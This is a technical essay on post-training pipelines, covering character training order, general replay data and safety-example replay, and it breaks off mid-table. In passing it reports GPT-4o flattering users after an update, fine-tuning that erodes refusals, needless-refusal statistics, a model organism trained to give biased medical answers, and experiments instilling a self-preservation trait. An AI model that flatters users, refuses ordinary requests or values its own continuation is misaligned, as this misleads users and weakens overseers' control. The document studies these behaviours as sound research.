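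The RLHF stage at the end of Amazon's pipeline raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 39 to 53 per cent. Chang and colleagues report scores on three search benchmarks from just before and just after that stage. Two scores barely changed and the third fell by 2.6 points, so a late stage with a subjective reward can leave at least some earlier skills largely intact.

Other developers put safety data in more than one stage. Olmo 3 uses CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should not comply, in both SFT (10,957 examples) and DPO (2,203 pairs), according to the training data table that Tice and colleagues reproduce. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes SFT that teaches the initial behaviour, followed by reinforcement learning that penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards safe answers for helpfulness.

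Olmo 3's refusals did not stay constant, even though both stages included safety data. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests. The instruct version gave unsafe answers to 3.0 per cent of one set after SFT and 3.9 per cent at the end of training. On the other set, the rate rose from 4.8 to 9.8 per cent. DPO raised the rate in both the instruct version and the version trained to reason at length.

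A pipeline can also omit preference training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with RLVR because a program can check the answer to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data. Any manner the model learned in SFT has to last through RLVR without further training to maintain it.

Many current pipelines have no clear "last" stage. Lambert says in *Post-training recipe evolution and advice* that industry post-training has a surprising number of stages, which fork and merge as well as follow one another. For its model Beam, the company Reflection trained one teacher for agent tasks and another for alignment, both from the same midtrained checkpoint, and then merged them by distillation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), safety conversations made up 1.6 per cent of the examples in the alignment teacher's SFT mixture but only 0.2 per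 cent of the tokens. Examples about the model's identity made up 0.5 per cent of the examples and 0.01 per cent of the tokens.

DeepSeek made a similar change in DeepSeek-V4, replacing a mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation from several teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final stage in which the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints to recover skills that later stages had weakened. The prompts come from those checkpoints' reinforcement learning data, so the stage does little to directly restore a trait that none of these prompts calls for.

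Public accounts leave out most of what someone would need to decide when to do character training. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, describes character training as largely unexplored in public as of mid-2026 and says that laboratories make small changes to personality over time that public benchmarks often don't show. Wang and colleagues say that technical reports give few training details and rarely compare alternatives under controlled conditions. Chang and colleagues are unusually open about their data and results, and acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full ablations. But their table of progress scores each stage mainly on the benchmarks it targeted, so readers can't use the table to follow a disposition through the eight stages. Their main comparison also includes no test of safety or over-refusal.

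### Manner, conduct and capability

A late stage may change how a model talks more than what it does. Maiya and colleagues say character training changes manner more than content, and their personas were much harder to detect in agent tasks than in chat. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests a reason. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and adding it to that activity strengthens the trait. Vectors extracted early in pretraining still worked on the model after post-training. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength, with most of the suppression happening during DPO.

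Adjusting the strength of a disposition can still change conduct a great deal. Training on a thousand refusals cut the share of requests that s1.1-32B answered harmfully from 60 per cent to under 1 per cent. The persona binding that Minder and colleagues describe can also have a large effect. In one comparison, the gap between pretraining recipes grew from 2.8 points before SFT to 18.2 points after SFT in the persona's voice. A developer who wants a late stage to affect conduct should include tasks in which the trait changes an action. A task for candour, for example, might require an agent to report its own failed test run to the user.

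Damage to capability is the more serious objection, since *Safety Tax* shows it can be large. One way to address it is to change the training method. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares SFT and reinforcement learning as ways to make two finished reasoning models safer. Reinforcement learning gave the best safety scores and preserved performance in mathematics and science, which fits the earlier finding that it causes less forgetting than SFT.

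Latif and colleagues restored refusals in a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with only 30 training prompts. Their method makes 30 copies of the model with random changes to the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. Answers score well for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The method also pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The researchers include a prompt to behave safely during training and remove it for testing. The rate of unsafe answers fell while accuracy in mathematics largely held. However, the same Claude model judged the answers in training and in testing, so the gain may partly reflect that judge's preferences.

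During safety training, developers can also freeze the parameters critical for reasoning, as in RPSA, a method listed in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). A simpler option is to include reasoning problems in the last training stage, as DeepSeek and Microsoft did.

A last stage can restore earlier skills. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, web search, online shopping and instruction following, in that order. The shopping stage cut its accuracy on a search test from 45 to 15 per cent, and the instruction-following stage raised it to 34 per cent. Instruction following is not the same as character training, but a stage that restores a general habit of answering properly may recover skills that a narrow stage suppressed.

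### Updates and interleaving

Character training placed last stays last only until the next update. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that developers keep revising deployed models and that each revision risks eroding earlier training. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using thumbs-up ratings from users, and the model began flattering people and encouraging bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Lambert notes that OpenAI's offline evaluations and user trials had not caught the change.

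To update the model's capabilities, the developer can keep a copy from before the character stage, apply each update to that copy, and rerun character training for every release, so that character training always comes last. This can take very little compute. Training on Huang and colleagues' 1,000 refusals took ten minutes on eight H200 chips, and training on the longer SafeChain examples took fifteen. Retesting the trait and the model's other skills for each release will usually take more work than the training.

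Placing character training last doesn't help when an update targets the assistant's manner, as it did with GPT-4o. The update and the character stage then train conflicting behaviours, and the developer has to decide which it wants. It also doesn't help with open models, because a customer can fine-tune the model after the character stage.

An alternative to giving persona training its own stage is to interleave it with every other kind of post-training. In the most ambitious version, developers design the whole process around the character, from pretraining onwards. Supporters of this version argue that stages have no clear boundaries in practice, since laboratories constantly train, evaluate, rearrange the pipeline and train again.

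Reflection's experience with Beam supports this view. Training the model on tasks that required it to ask users for missing information also made it ask needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection fixed this by adding two graders to the reward, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer. A developer who leaves character until the end may have to find and undo many such side effects at once.

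Interleaving can also make a final stage of reinforcement learning more effective. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the model's answers show a trait, and $g$ measures how much better those answers score than the others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* estimates how quickly training changes the log odds $L$ of the trait:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta \, g \, \pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. The product $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when half the answers show the trait and about 0.01 when only one in a hundred does, so the log odds rise 25 times more slowly in the second case. Reflection fitted the constant on one run, and a related formula then predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. If earlier stages have nearly eliminated a trait, a last stage of reinforcement learning will have few answers showing it to reinforce, and the developer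 will need some SFT first. Reflection used SFT in this way for Beam's identity and its habit of admitting ignorance.

Interleaving has drawbacks too. Every stage needs trait examples in a form it can use, and revising the trait means rerunning every stage. If the trait fades anyway, the cause is harder to find because no single stage was responsible for the trait. Olmo 3 also shows that including some safety data in a stage may not stop it from weakening refusal. A developer can combine the two approaches by adding a small share of trait examples throughout and then running a short character stage at the end. Ung and colleagues' success with 5 per cent of the safety data suggests that this last stage could be small.

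### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to move only the character stage while holding its data and compute fixed. Ung and colleagues reversed the order of two stages, but neither stage taught a character, and the two were not part of a larger pipeline. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept one order. Minder and colleagues compared introducing persona data at different times, but only before post-training. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compares training methods from the same checkpoint with matched budgets, but it tests how well a model plays a persona given in the prompt, which is a different skill from keeping a character by default.

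An open base model of about 7 billion parameters would be enough for a first test, using Olmo 3's public post-training data and one of Maiya and colleagues' constitutions. The experiment needs six versions of the model.

| Version | Order of training |
|---|---|
| First | Character, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| After SFT | SFT, character, DPO, RLVR |
| After DPO | SFT, DPO, character, RLVR |
| Last | SFT, DPO, RLVR, character |
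| Interleaved | SFT, DPO and RLVR, each with a share of the character examples |
| Control | SFT, DPO, RLVR, neutral text |

Every version except the control would train on the same character examples for the same number of tokens, and the control would train on the same amount of neutral text. Character training should use SFT in every version that includes it, because DPO pairs are awkward to insert into RLVR. The best learning rate may depend on where character training is placed, so each version needs the same small learning-rate search.

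If the model writes its own character examples, they will differ depending on when character training happens, and the experiment will no longer vary only the order. The main comparison should therefore use one fixed set of answers from another model. Repeating the runs that place character training first and last, with answers that each model writes for itself, would show whether this choice changes the result.

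The tests should cover harmful compliance, over-refusal, capability, and the trait in both chat and agent tasks. With 1,000 independent prompts and a trait that shows in about half the answers, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 2.2 percentage points. The test would detect a difference of 6 percentage points 80% of the time. Each version also needs about three random seeds.

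Testing only once, right after post-training, unfairly favors the version that had character training last, because no later training has eroded its character. Every version should therefore receive the same product update, such as SFT on new coding data, and be tested again. If the character-last version leads both times, training character last is the better choice even for a product that changes often. If the interleaved version overtakes it after the update, a developer who can't rerun the character stage for every release should interleave.

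## Mixing general data into the character stage

A character stage can damage a model's abilities wherever it comes in the sequence. Developers often have a stronger model write the trait examples, because it can follow a long constitution more closely than the model being trained (the student). The student then learns the stronger model's way of reasoning along with the trait, which may work less well for it than its own. General replay, which adds ordinary questions and answers to the stage, can prevent most of this damage. In the best-documented experiment, it worked only when the student had written the answers and they were mixed in from the start.

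### How another model's answers do damage

Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, trained several open models on other models' answers to Alpaca's chat prompts. Scores on IFEval (following explicit instructions) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) hardly changed, but some of the trained models became much worse at mathematics, especially on harder problems that need long reasoning. Removing the mathematics from the training prompts made no difference.

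Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation. General damage to the weights doesn't explain the decline either. In one test, half the training examples were the student's own answers and half were the teacher's, with a different tag in the prompt for each. The student later reasoned badly under the teacher's tag but normally under its own.

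Prasanna and colleagues conclude that the student adopts an unfamiliar reasoning style, whose phrases, steps and checks differ from those its earlier training made effective. The student mostly keeps its underlying ability. A small amount of training on chat answers it had written beforehand usually restored its benchmark scores, although those answers were unrelated to the benchmarks.

A coding experiment also suggests that training on a teacher model's reasoning can harm other skills. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, using a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the teacher. When the teacher wrote the reasoning and Qwen wrote the final answer, Qwen's score on the science test GPQA fell from 60.2 to 54.3 per cent. When the models swapped roles, the score was 60.4. A developer might therefore leave the teacher's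 reasoning out of the trait examples. But training on the teacher's final answers still cut accuracy on one programming benchmark from 55 to 35 per cent, so leaving out the reasoning doesn't protect the skill that the examples exercise.

### The Qwen3-32B experiment

De la Fuente and Conmy tested general replay on the philosophy of impermanence that Li and colleagues used as a character specification. Claude Opus wrote 9,963 trait examples, each with its reasoning. The misalignment rate is the average of how often the model took lethal action and how often it leaked data, so a lower rate means a stronger trait.

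The table shows the main recipes, in per cent. All but the last two rows of training used Claude's examples unchanged.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 70 | about 43 |
| Trait examples only | 48.0 | about 2 |
| Trait examples with Qwen's general answers mixed in | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Trait examples first, Qwen's general answers afterwards | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| Trait examples without the 5% of tokens least likely under Qwen | 63.3 | 4.3 |
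| Trait examples written by Qwen itself | 60.6 | 12.1 |

Training Qwen on Claude's examples instilled the trait almost completely but lowered its GPQA score by 22 points. To prevent this loss, de la Fuente and Conmy had the original Qwen answer 2,956 generic instructions unrelated to the trait, and kept its long reasoning with each answer. They shuffled these answers into the trait examples before training, so they made up 23 per cent of the total. The resulting model scored within about a point of the original on GPQA. Its misalignment was about 2 points higher than with trait examples alone, only about 5 per cent of the 41-point effect.

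The mixed result is an average of three runs. GPQA has 198 questions, so a single score near 70 has a standard error of about 3 points, and the scores of 68.7, 70 and 71.2 are effectively equal. These runs trained only a LoRA adapter. A single run that updated every weight gave a similar result. Mixing raised GPQA from 50.5 to 65.2 per cent and the share of questions the model finished from 71 to 96 per cent. Misalignment rose from 1.3 to 4.8 per cent. The general examples added about 30 per cent to the number of training steps, and Qwen also had to generate them.

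If every example counts equally, a share of 23 per cent gives the general data a weight $\lambda$ of about 0.3. The weight could be larger if the program averages over tokens, because the general answers contained long reasoning. That reasoning seems to matter, since the GPQA score rose only from 48 to 51 per cent when de la Fuente and Conmy added ordinary instruction data without step-by-step reasoning.

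The experiment doesn't show whether the student still reasons well on prompts that call for the trait. The tag experiment shows that a model can keep its own style for one kind of prompt and a teacher's style for another. GPQA questions are probably closer to the generic instructions than to questions about impermanence, so the student could score well on GPQA and still reason badly about impermanence. A developer should check this directly, for instance by placing a calculation inside a conversation that also calls for the trait.

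### Why adding the data afterwards removes the trait

Adding the general answers after the trait examples also restored GPQA, but misalignment returned to 41 per cent. With an installed rate of 2 and a base rate of 43, the share of the trait lost is

$$\frac{41 - 2}{43 - 2} \approx 0.95$$

This figure is approximate. The base rate varied from about 40 to 46 per cent between sessions, which puts the loss between 89 and 103 per cent. The run also came from an earlier series of experiments and did not continue from the exact checkpoint used for comparison, so the installed rate in the formula comes from other runs. De la Fuente and Conmy give two rates of lethal action for the run, 48 per cent in the text and 35.3 per cent in the table. The average of 41 per cent uses the lower rate. With the higher one, misalignment would be about 47 per cent and the loss would exceed 100 per cent. On any of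 these figures, little or none of the trait was left.

The loss on the general data suggests why. Let $p_0$ be the original model's probabilities for answers to a prompt $x$, and $p_\theta$ those of the model in training. The average loss on the original model's own answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}[-\log p_\theta(y|x)] = H(p_0) + D_{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_0)$ is constant, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, meaning the model answers these prompts exactly as the original did. Training a stage only on these answers pulls the model back towards the original, and no term in the loss preserves the trait. Mixing in trait examples adds such a term for the whole stage. One set of weights can fit both sets of examples reasonably well because their prompts differ.

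A much smaller amount may do less harm. Xu, Prasanna and Westover (2026), in *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, found that training a model on a few hundred of its earlier answers often restored its mathematical ability without undoing much of the preceding behavioural change. This brief training is therefore worth trying on a finished character model that is too expensive to retrain, with a test of the trait every few steps.

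Mixing may also help the character survive later stages. In de la Fuente and Conmy's wash-out tests, the trait survived better after mixed training than after training on trait examples alone. Most of those comparisons rely on single runs, and the choice of general prompts also affected the result.

### Who should write the general answers

De la Fuente and Conmy repeated the mixture with the same 2,956 prompts but had Claude Sonnet write the answers and the reasoning. The model scored 38.9 per cent on GPQA and finished barely half the questions. With Qwen's answers, it scored 71.7 per cent and finished 99 per cent. Misalignment was between 1 and 2 per cent in both cases. They ran each version once, but they had recorded their prediction in advance, and the gap is far too large to be sampling noise on 198 questions.

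The equation also explains this. If Sonnet writes the answers, its probabilities replace $p_0$, and the loss is lowest when the student answers like Sonnet. The general data then train the student away from its own style on the prompts meant to preserve that style.

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction when teaching new facts to three models of about 4 billion parameters. It measured the average percentage-point drop on five general benchmarks for several kinds of replay.

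| What training replayed | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 |
| Text the model generated without a prompt | 9.2 |
| General instructions with a dataset's answers | 7.5 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers | 3.1 |
| The same, matching the model's full token probabilities | 2.4 |

The models learned about the same number of new facts in every case. The source of the answers mattered more than whether training matched the sampled text or the full probabilities, so a developer can use ordinary SFT examples and lose little. These experiments taught facts rather than traits, but they support having the student write the answers and using real instructions as prompts.

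Another model from the student's family may rewrite the trait examples almost as well as the student does. In smaller experiments with Qwen3.5-4B, de la Fuente and Conmy held the prompts and first drafts fixed and varied which model rewrote the examples. GPQA accuracy was 67 to 69 per cent when the student rewrote them, and about the same when the larger Qwen3.6-27B did. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Sonnet lowered it to 57 to 60 per cent.

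An author's text did more damage the less probable it was under the student model, which suggests a way to screen authors before training that takes little compute. But Prasanna and colleagues found only a weak relation across their larger set of models. They also found that lists of numbers did little damage despite being less probable under the student than chat answers. The screen may help choose between authors who write similar prose, but it can't replace a capability test.

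The student's own answers also need filtering, because replaying bad ones can be worse than replaying good answers from another source. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on eight tasks in sequence and replayed a small number of examples from earlier tasks. With replay at 10 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 1.4 points on the earlier tasks when the replayed answers came from the original datasets, 0.7 when they were its own high-scoring answers, and 3.5 when they were its own low-scoring answers.

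Another filter selected the answers to which the model gave the highest average token probability. It needs no answer key and worked nearly as well overall, but it let through fluent mistakes in arithmetic. Checking answers with a program is better where that is possible.

### When the student writes the trait examples

If training on another model's reasoning causes the damage, the student could write the trait examples as well as the general answers. When Qwen3-32B did this, it scored 60.6 per cent on GPQA and 12.1 on misalignment. Both results were worse than when Claude wrote the trait examples and Qwen wrote only the general answers.

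The smaller models show the same trade-off more directly. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals and, separately, to value its own continued operation. They started from drafts by GPT-4.1 and had either GPT-4.1 or Qwen rewrite them to make the reasons for the behaviour more explicit. Qwen's rewrites preserved more GPQA accuracy than GPT-4.1's but produced weaker traits, and accuracy still fell several points below the original model's.

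The trade-off can depend on the trait. Concern for animals reached 1.65 on a 0-to-5 scale with Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites and 2.03 with GPT-4.1's. For self-preservation, Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites worked about as well as the student's own. A developer can first try a larger model from the student's family, then switch to an unrelated model if the trait is too weak.

Two other methods keep the stronger model's content but less of its style. One excludes from the loss the 5 per cent of the teacher's tokens that are least likely under the original student. With this method, Qwen3-32B's trait was nearly as strong as with the mixture, but the model recovered less capability (see table). Combining the method with the mixture raised misalignment to 14 per cent without improving GPQA, so it is better used instead of mixing than alongside it.

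The other method alternates between the two models within an answer. In the coding experiment by Huang, Yang and colleagues, Qwen wrote connecting phrases and the final answer, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote the parts that solved the problem. Small classifiers determined where to switch. Training on these mixed answers raised Qwen's score on OJBench, a hard programming test, from 18.8 to 25.4 per cent, whereas training on answers written wholly by the larger model lowered it to 8.7 per cent. The method is less obviously suited to character training, because the phrasing it leaves to the student model is often part of the trait.

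Their experiment also shows that mixing can fail. When half the answers came from Qwen and half from GPT-OSS-120B, the OJBench score was still only 11.9 per cent. Both halves covered programming, so the model was trained on two competing styles for the same kind of prompt. In de la Fuente and Conmy's mixture, Claude answered one kind of prompt and Qwen another. The coding runs also made up to nine passes over the data, compared with one for that mixture, which could have done more damage.

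Maiya and colleagues may have avoided much of the problem because the student model wrote its own SFT transcripts, though their fixed-option benchmarks could have missed such damage. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning without replay lowered scores on a fixed-option test by only 0.4 points on average, while scores on tests that required written answers fell by 35 points.

### What chat data can do to reasoning

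*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) reported a side effect of using a public chat dataset as the general data. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions, with and without an equal number of chat examples mixed in. A judge model then had to tell the trained and original models apart by their reasoning on school mathematics problems.

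Chat data made the reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. The score fell by 0.03 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 means the judge did no better than chance. The reasoning had come to resemble the datasets in formatting. After training with Dolci, the public post-training data for Olmo 3, 11.1 per cent of reasoning traces used bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original Llama. A second dataset, UltraFeedback, made the traces terse and halved their line count.

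The effect is modest, and a change in formatting need not make reasoning less accurate. The chat data might also look better in a character stage. In this study they were the only prose in training, because the medical examples contained only the chosen answer. In a character stage, trait examples written by another model would already have changed the style of the reasoning. The study did not test chat answers written by Llama itself, which should introduce much less of a foreign style.

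Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend merging the trained model back towards the original instead. If $W_0$ are the original weights and $W_t$ the trained ones, the merged weights are

$$W = (1-q)W_0 + qW_t$$

In one of their models, trained with DPO, the planted bias was as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, and became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Over the range they tried, medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 per cent of the original model's. Merging requires no further training, so a developer can score several values of $q$ in an afternoon. But a bias in multiple-choice answers is a simpler target than a character, and a subtle trait might fade sooner.

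### Choosing the mixture

A lower learning rate is worth trying before mixing in any general data. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can greatly reduce the damage specialised fine-tuning does to general capabilities. The KL divergence between the trained and original models on the trait prompts is also worth recording, because *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) found that this divergence, measured on the new task, determines how much a model forgets. Some of the divergence comes from learning the trait itself, so it is useful for comparing recipes that install the trait equally well.

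If capability still falls, a developer can collect general prompts that cover what the product must do. Shi and colleagues divided theirs equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. They did not test whether replay protects abilities the prompts don't cover, such as safe behaviour, so a developer who needs to preserve refusals should include harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

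The model from just before the character stage should answer these prompts, using its usual chat format and reasoning. The training data should exclude unfinished answers and any that fail a check. Each example should keep its own reasoning setting. De la Fuente and Conmy found that forcing one setting on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning can train the model to leave its reasoning blank, which reduces both capability and the trait.

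The old answers are also written in the old manner. This is harmless for a trait that concerns only certain situations, such as whether an agent leaks data. But if the assistant should be warm or candid in every reply, thousands of plain answers are examples of replies without the trait. In that case, the developer can have the student write the general answers with the constitution in its system prompt, then remove the prompt before training. Prasanna and colleagues similarly prompted models to talk like pirates and trained them on the results. Capability barely fell, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate speech. No one has yet shown that this works as well for a subtle character.

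A reasonable start is to make 20 to 25 per cent of the examples general, with one further run at half that share and another at double. De la Fuente and Conmy report results for only one share. Shi and colleagues used equal numbers of new and general examples but gave the general ones a weight of 0.25, close to the 0.3 implied by the Qwen mixture. When they raised the weight to 4, one model learned a quarter fewer new facts. Whatever the share, the general examples should be shuffled in from the first step.

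Every trial should include a run on the trait examples alone, so that the developer can see what adding general data weakens and what it preserves. The following signs help the developer decide what to change.

| Sign | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| More unfinished answers, or lower scores only where the model must write out its reasoning | The student has adopted the teacher's style | Add the student's own answers with reasoning |
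| Capability recovers but the trait fades | Too much general data, or general data added too late | Lower the share or mix from the start |
| The trait appears on trait prompts but not in ordinary requests | General answers show the old manner | Rewrite them in character |
| Reasoning is sound on general prompts but poor on trait prompts | The model has learned a separate style for each | Have the student rewrite the reasoning in some trait examples |
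| New formatting appears in the reasoning | The general answers came from elsewhere | Replace them with the student's own |

Answer length is an early warning sign that can be measured without a judge. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the median answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20 after fine-tuning without replay. On questions the original model had answered correctly, trained models failed less than 20 per cent of the time when their answers stayed within 25 per cent of the original length, and far more often when the answers were much shorter or longer. A character may be meant to change the length of conversational answers, so this check works best on mathematics and coding prompts, where the trait should not make answers shorter.

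## Replaying trait examples during later supervised fine-tuning

Developers can replay trait examples to try to protect a character during later SFT, such as training on code or customer support. They have to choose how many examples to add, which ones, and whether to train the model on supplied answers or on its own earlier output. Nearly all experiments on these choices use refusal of harmful requests as the trait.

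### How many examples, and which

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3 per cent of the training data, made a model like Llama much safer without noticeably lowering its benchmark scores. Too many demonstrations made it refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

Their Llama had no earlier safety training to lose. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, tested the same safety data on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had already been safety-trained. One pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions raised its rate of highly harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. With 250 safety examples mixed in, the rate was 21.8 per cent. With 500 it was 19.7 per cent, and with 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent. Adding more than 250 examples hardly helped, and the rate stayed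 far above the original 5.5 per cent.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples are most effective. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a small sample of the 2,483 safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues. Some of the answers in that pool refuse harmful requests, others help with harmless ones, and a few refuse harmless ones. In trials with 50 examples of a single type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The method with the most consistent results uses only those refusals and draws equally from each category of harm. The table compares the attack success rates, in per cent, of this method and random sampling. With no safety examples, the rate was about 58 per cent.

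| Safety examples added | Random sample | Refusals balanced across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Selection helps most in the middle of this range. Matching 150 selected examples would take about 200 random ones, so selection saves perhaps a quarter of the examples when they are scarce. With 500 examples, the two methods are within each other's margin of error. One attack in five still succeeds with 150 selected examples. The abstract's figure of a 41 per cent reduction in harm from 0.05 per cent extra data overstates the benefit. It seems to describe a result that used 100 examples, which is 0.5 per cent of 20,000, and came from a single run of a method that did slightly worse with 150.

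Refusal examples may not be scarce, since Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 3,000 unsafe answers as refusals for roughly 70 cents. Good examples of a subtler trait take more work to produce, so selection may matter more for those traits. For candour, the equivalent would be to pick answers that an assistant without the trait would clearly not have given, and to spread them across the situations where candour is difficult.

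Refusal examples also have to stay in proportion to the rest of the training data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese-language model whose developers expanded the safety stage from 50 harmful seed prompts to 465 but left the amount of general data unchanged. The share of general data fell from 49 to 10.6 per cent, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of such requests. Their checks at this point used only 34 harmless prompts, so the size of the effect is a rough estimate.

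More examples can weaken the behaviour they are meant to protect. *DataRx* (2026) reports that adding a small amount of data from Aegis, a public safety dataset, sharply cut the attack success rate of models fine-tuned on school mathematics, but that in some cases a larger share raised it again. The paper suggests that the chosen examples covered too few kinds of risk and that the model overfitted to those. Across three models, a lower attack success rate generally came with more needless refusals.

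### Making the examples when the originals are missing

A developer who fine-tunes someone else's open model seldom has the data that gave it its dispositions. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model reconstruct something similar before fine-tuning begins. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes user requests on a list of safety topics. The researchers discard trivial or garbled requests, near-duplicates and anything off the topic.
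2. The same model answers the remaining requests.
3. A separate safety classifier flags unsafe answers, usually under 10 per cent of the total. The researchers revise these instead of discarding them.
4. The resulting examples make up 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Half are revised answers, if there are enough of them.

They fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, and compared these examples with two public safety datasets. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

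| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | Model's own examples, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | 13.68 |

BeaverTails made three of the four models far less safe, so a dataset's label doesn't guarantee that its answers are safer than the model's own. OLMo 2 is the only model here with public training data, so the reconstructed safety data could be compared directly with the original. OLMo 2 gave unsafe answers 0.60 per cent of the time with the original data and 0.50 per cent with the reconstruction. This is encouraging, but the rate was below 1 per cent even without protection, so the comparison had little room to show a difference.

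Most of the improvement came from revising the unsafe answers. For Llama, mixing in its own unrevised answers lowered the average only from 6.28 to 5.91 per cent. Dropping the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99 per cent, and revising them instead lowered it to 0.58 per cent. Unrevised answers show the model what it already does, including the mistakes that the revisions correct. In some cases the fine-tuned Llama was safer than it had been before fine-tuning.

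That improvement may have come with more needless refusals, which Fang and colleagues did not measure. They scored only harmful answers and task accuracy. Accuracy mostly stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. Mistral was the exception, losing 9 points on a common-sense test and 4 on medical questions.

They also found that 30 per cent was worse than 10. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Llama's rate after mathematics training rose from 0.86 to 8.07 per cent. They attribute this to noise from the larger volume of synthetic data. Alternatively, the revised answers may have run out, and the larger share would then have contained more unrevised answers, which did little good at any stage.

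The same procedure could work for a trait. Right after character training, the model would write messages that call for the trait and answer them, and a judge would flag the answers that lack it. The developer would then rewrite the flagged answers and keep them. Fang and colleagues suggest extending their method to other kinds of alignment but have not tried this.

### Imitating answers or matching the earlier model

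The gap between revised and unrevised answers reflects a more general choice. Replay can train the model towards supplied answers, or it can hold the model to what it did before. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, by George Ruellan and Diana Benavides-Prado, separates the two with this loss:

$$L = CE(f_\theta(X), Y) + \beta \, CE(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r) + \alpha \, MSE(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r)$$

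The first term is ordinary SFT on the new task's prompts $X$ and answers $Y$, where $CE$ is the cross-entropy loss. The second is the same loss on replay prompts $X_r$ and their supplied answers $Y_r$. The third uses the mean squared difference, $MSE$, between two models' logits, the raw scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary before they become probabilities. Here $f_\theta$ stands for the logits of the model being trained, and $Z_r$ holds the logits that the earlier model gave at each position of the same replay answers.

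Experience replay (ER) sets $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, so the model learns only to imitate the supplied answers. Dark experience replay (DER) sets $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, so it learns only to match the earlier model's scores. DER++ sets both to 1.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned two finished assistants, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three tasks in succession: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each model made three passes over the 5,000 examples for each task. They added the same 500 replay examples to each task's data, so each model trained on every replay example nine times. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. They kept only prompts that the original model already handled correctly.

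The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. "Harmful" is the percentage of 240 harmful requests that the model complied with. "Needless" is the percentage of 500 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that it refused.

| Training | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, needless | Llama, harmful | Llama, needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
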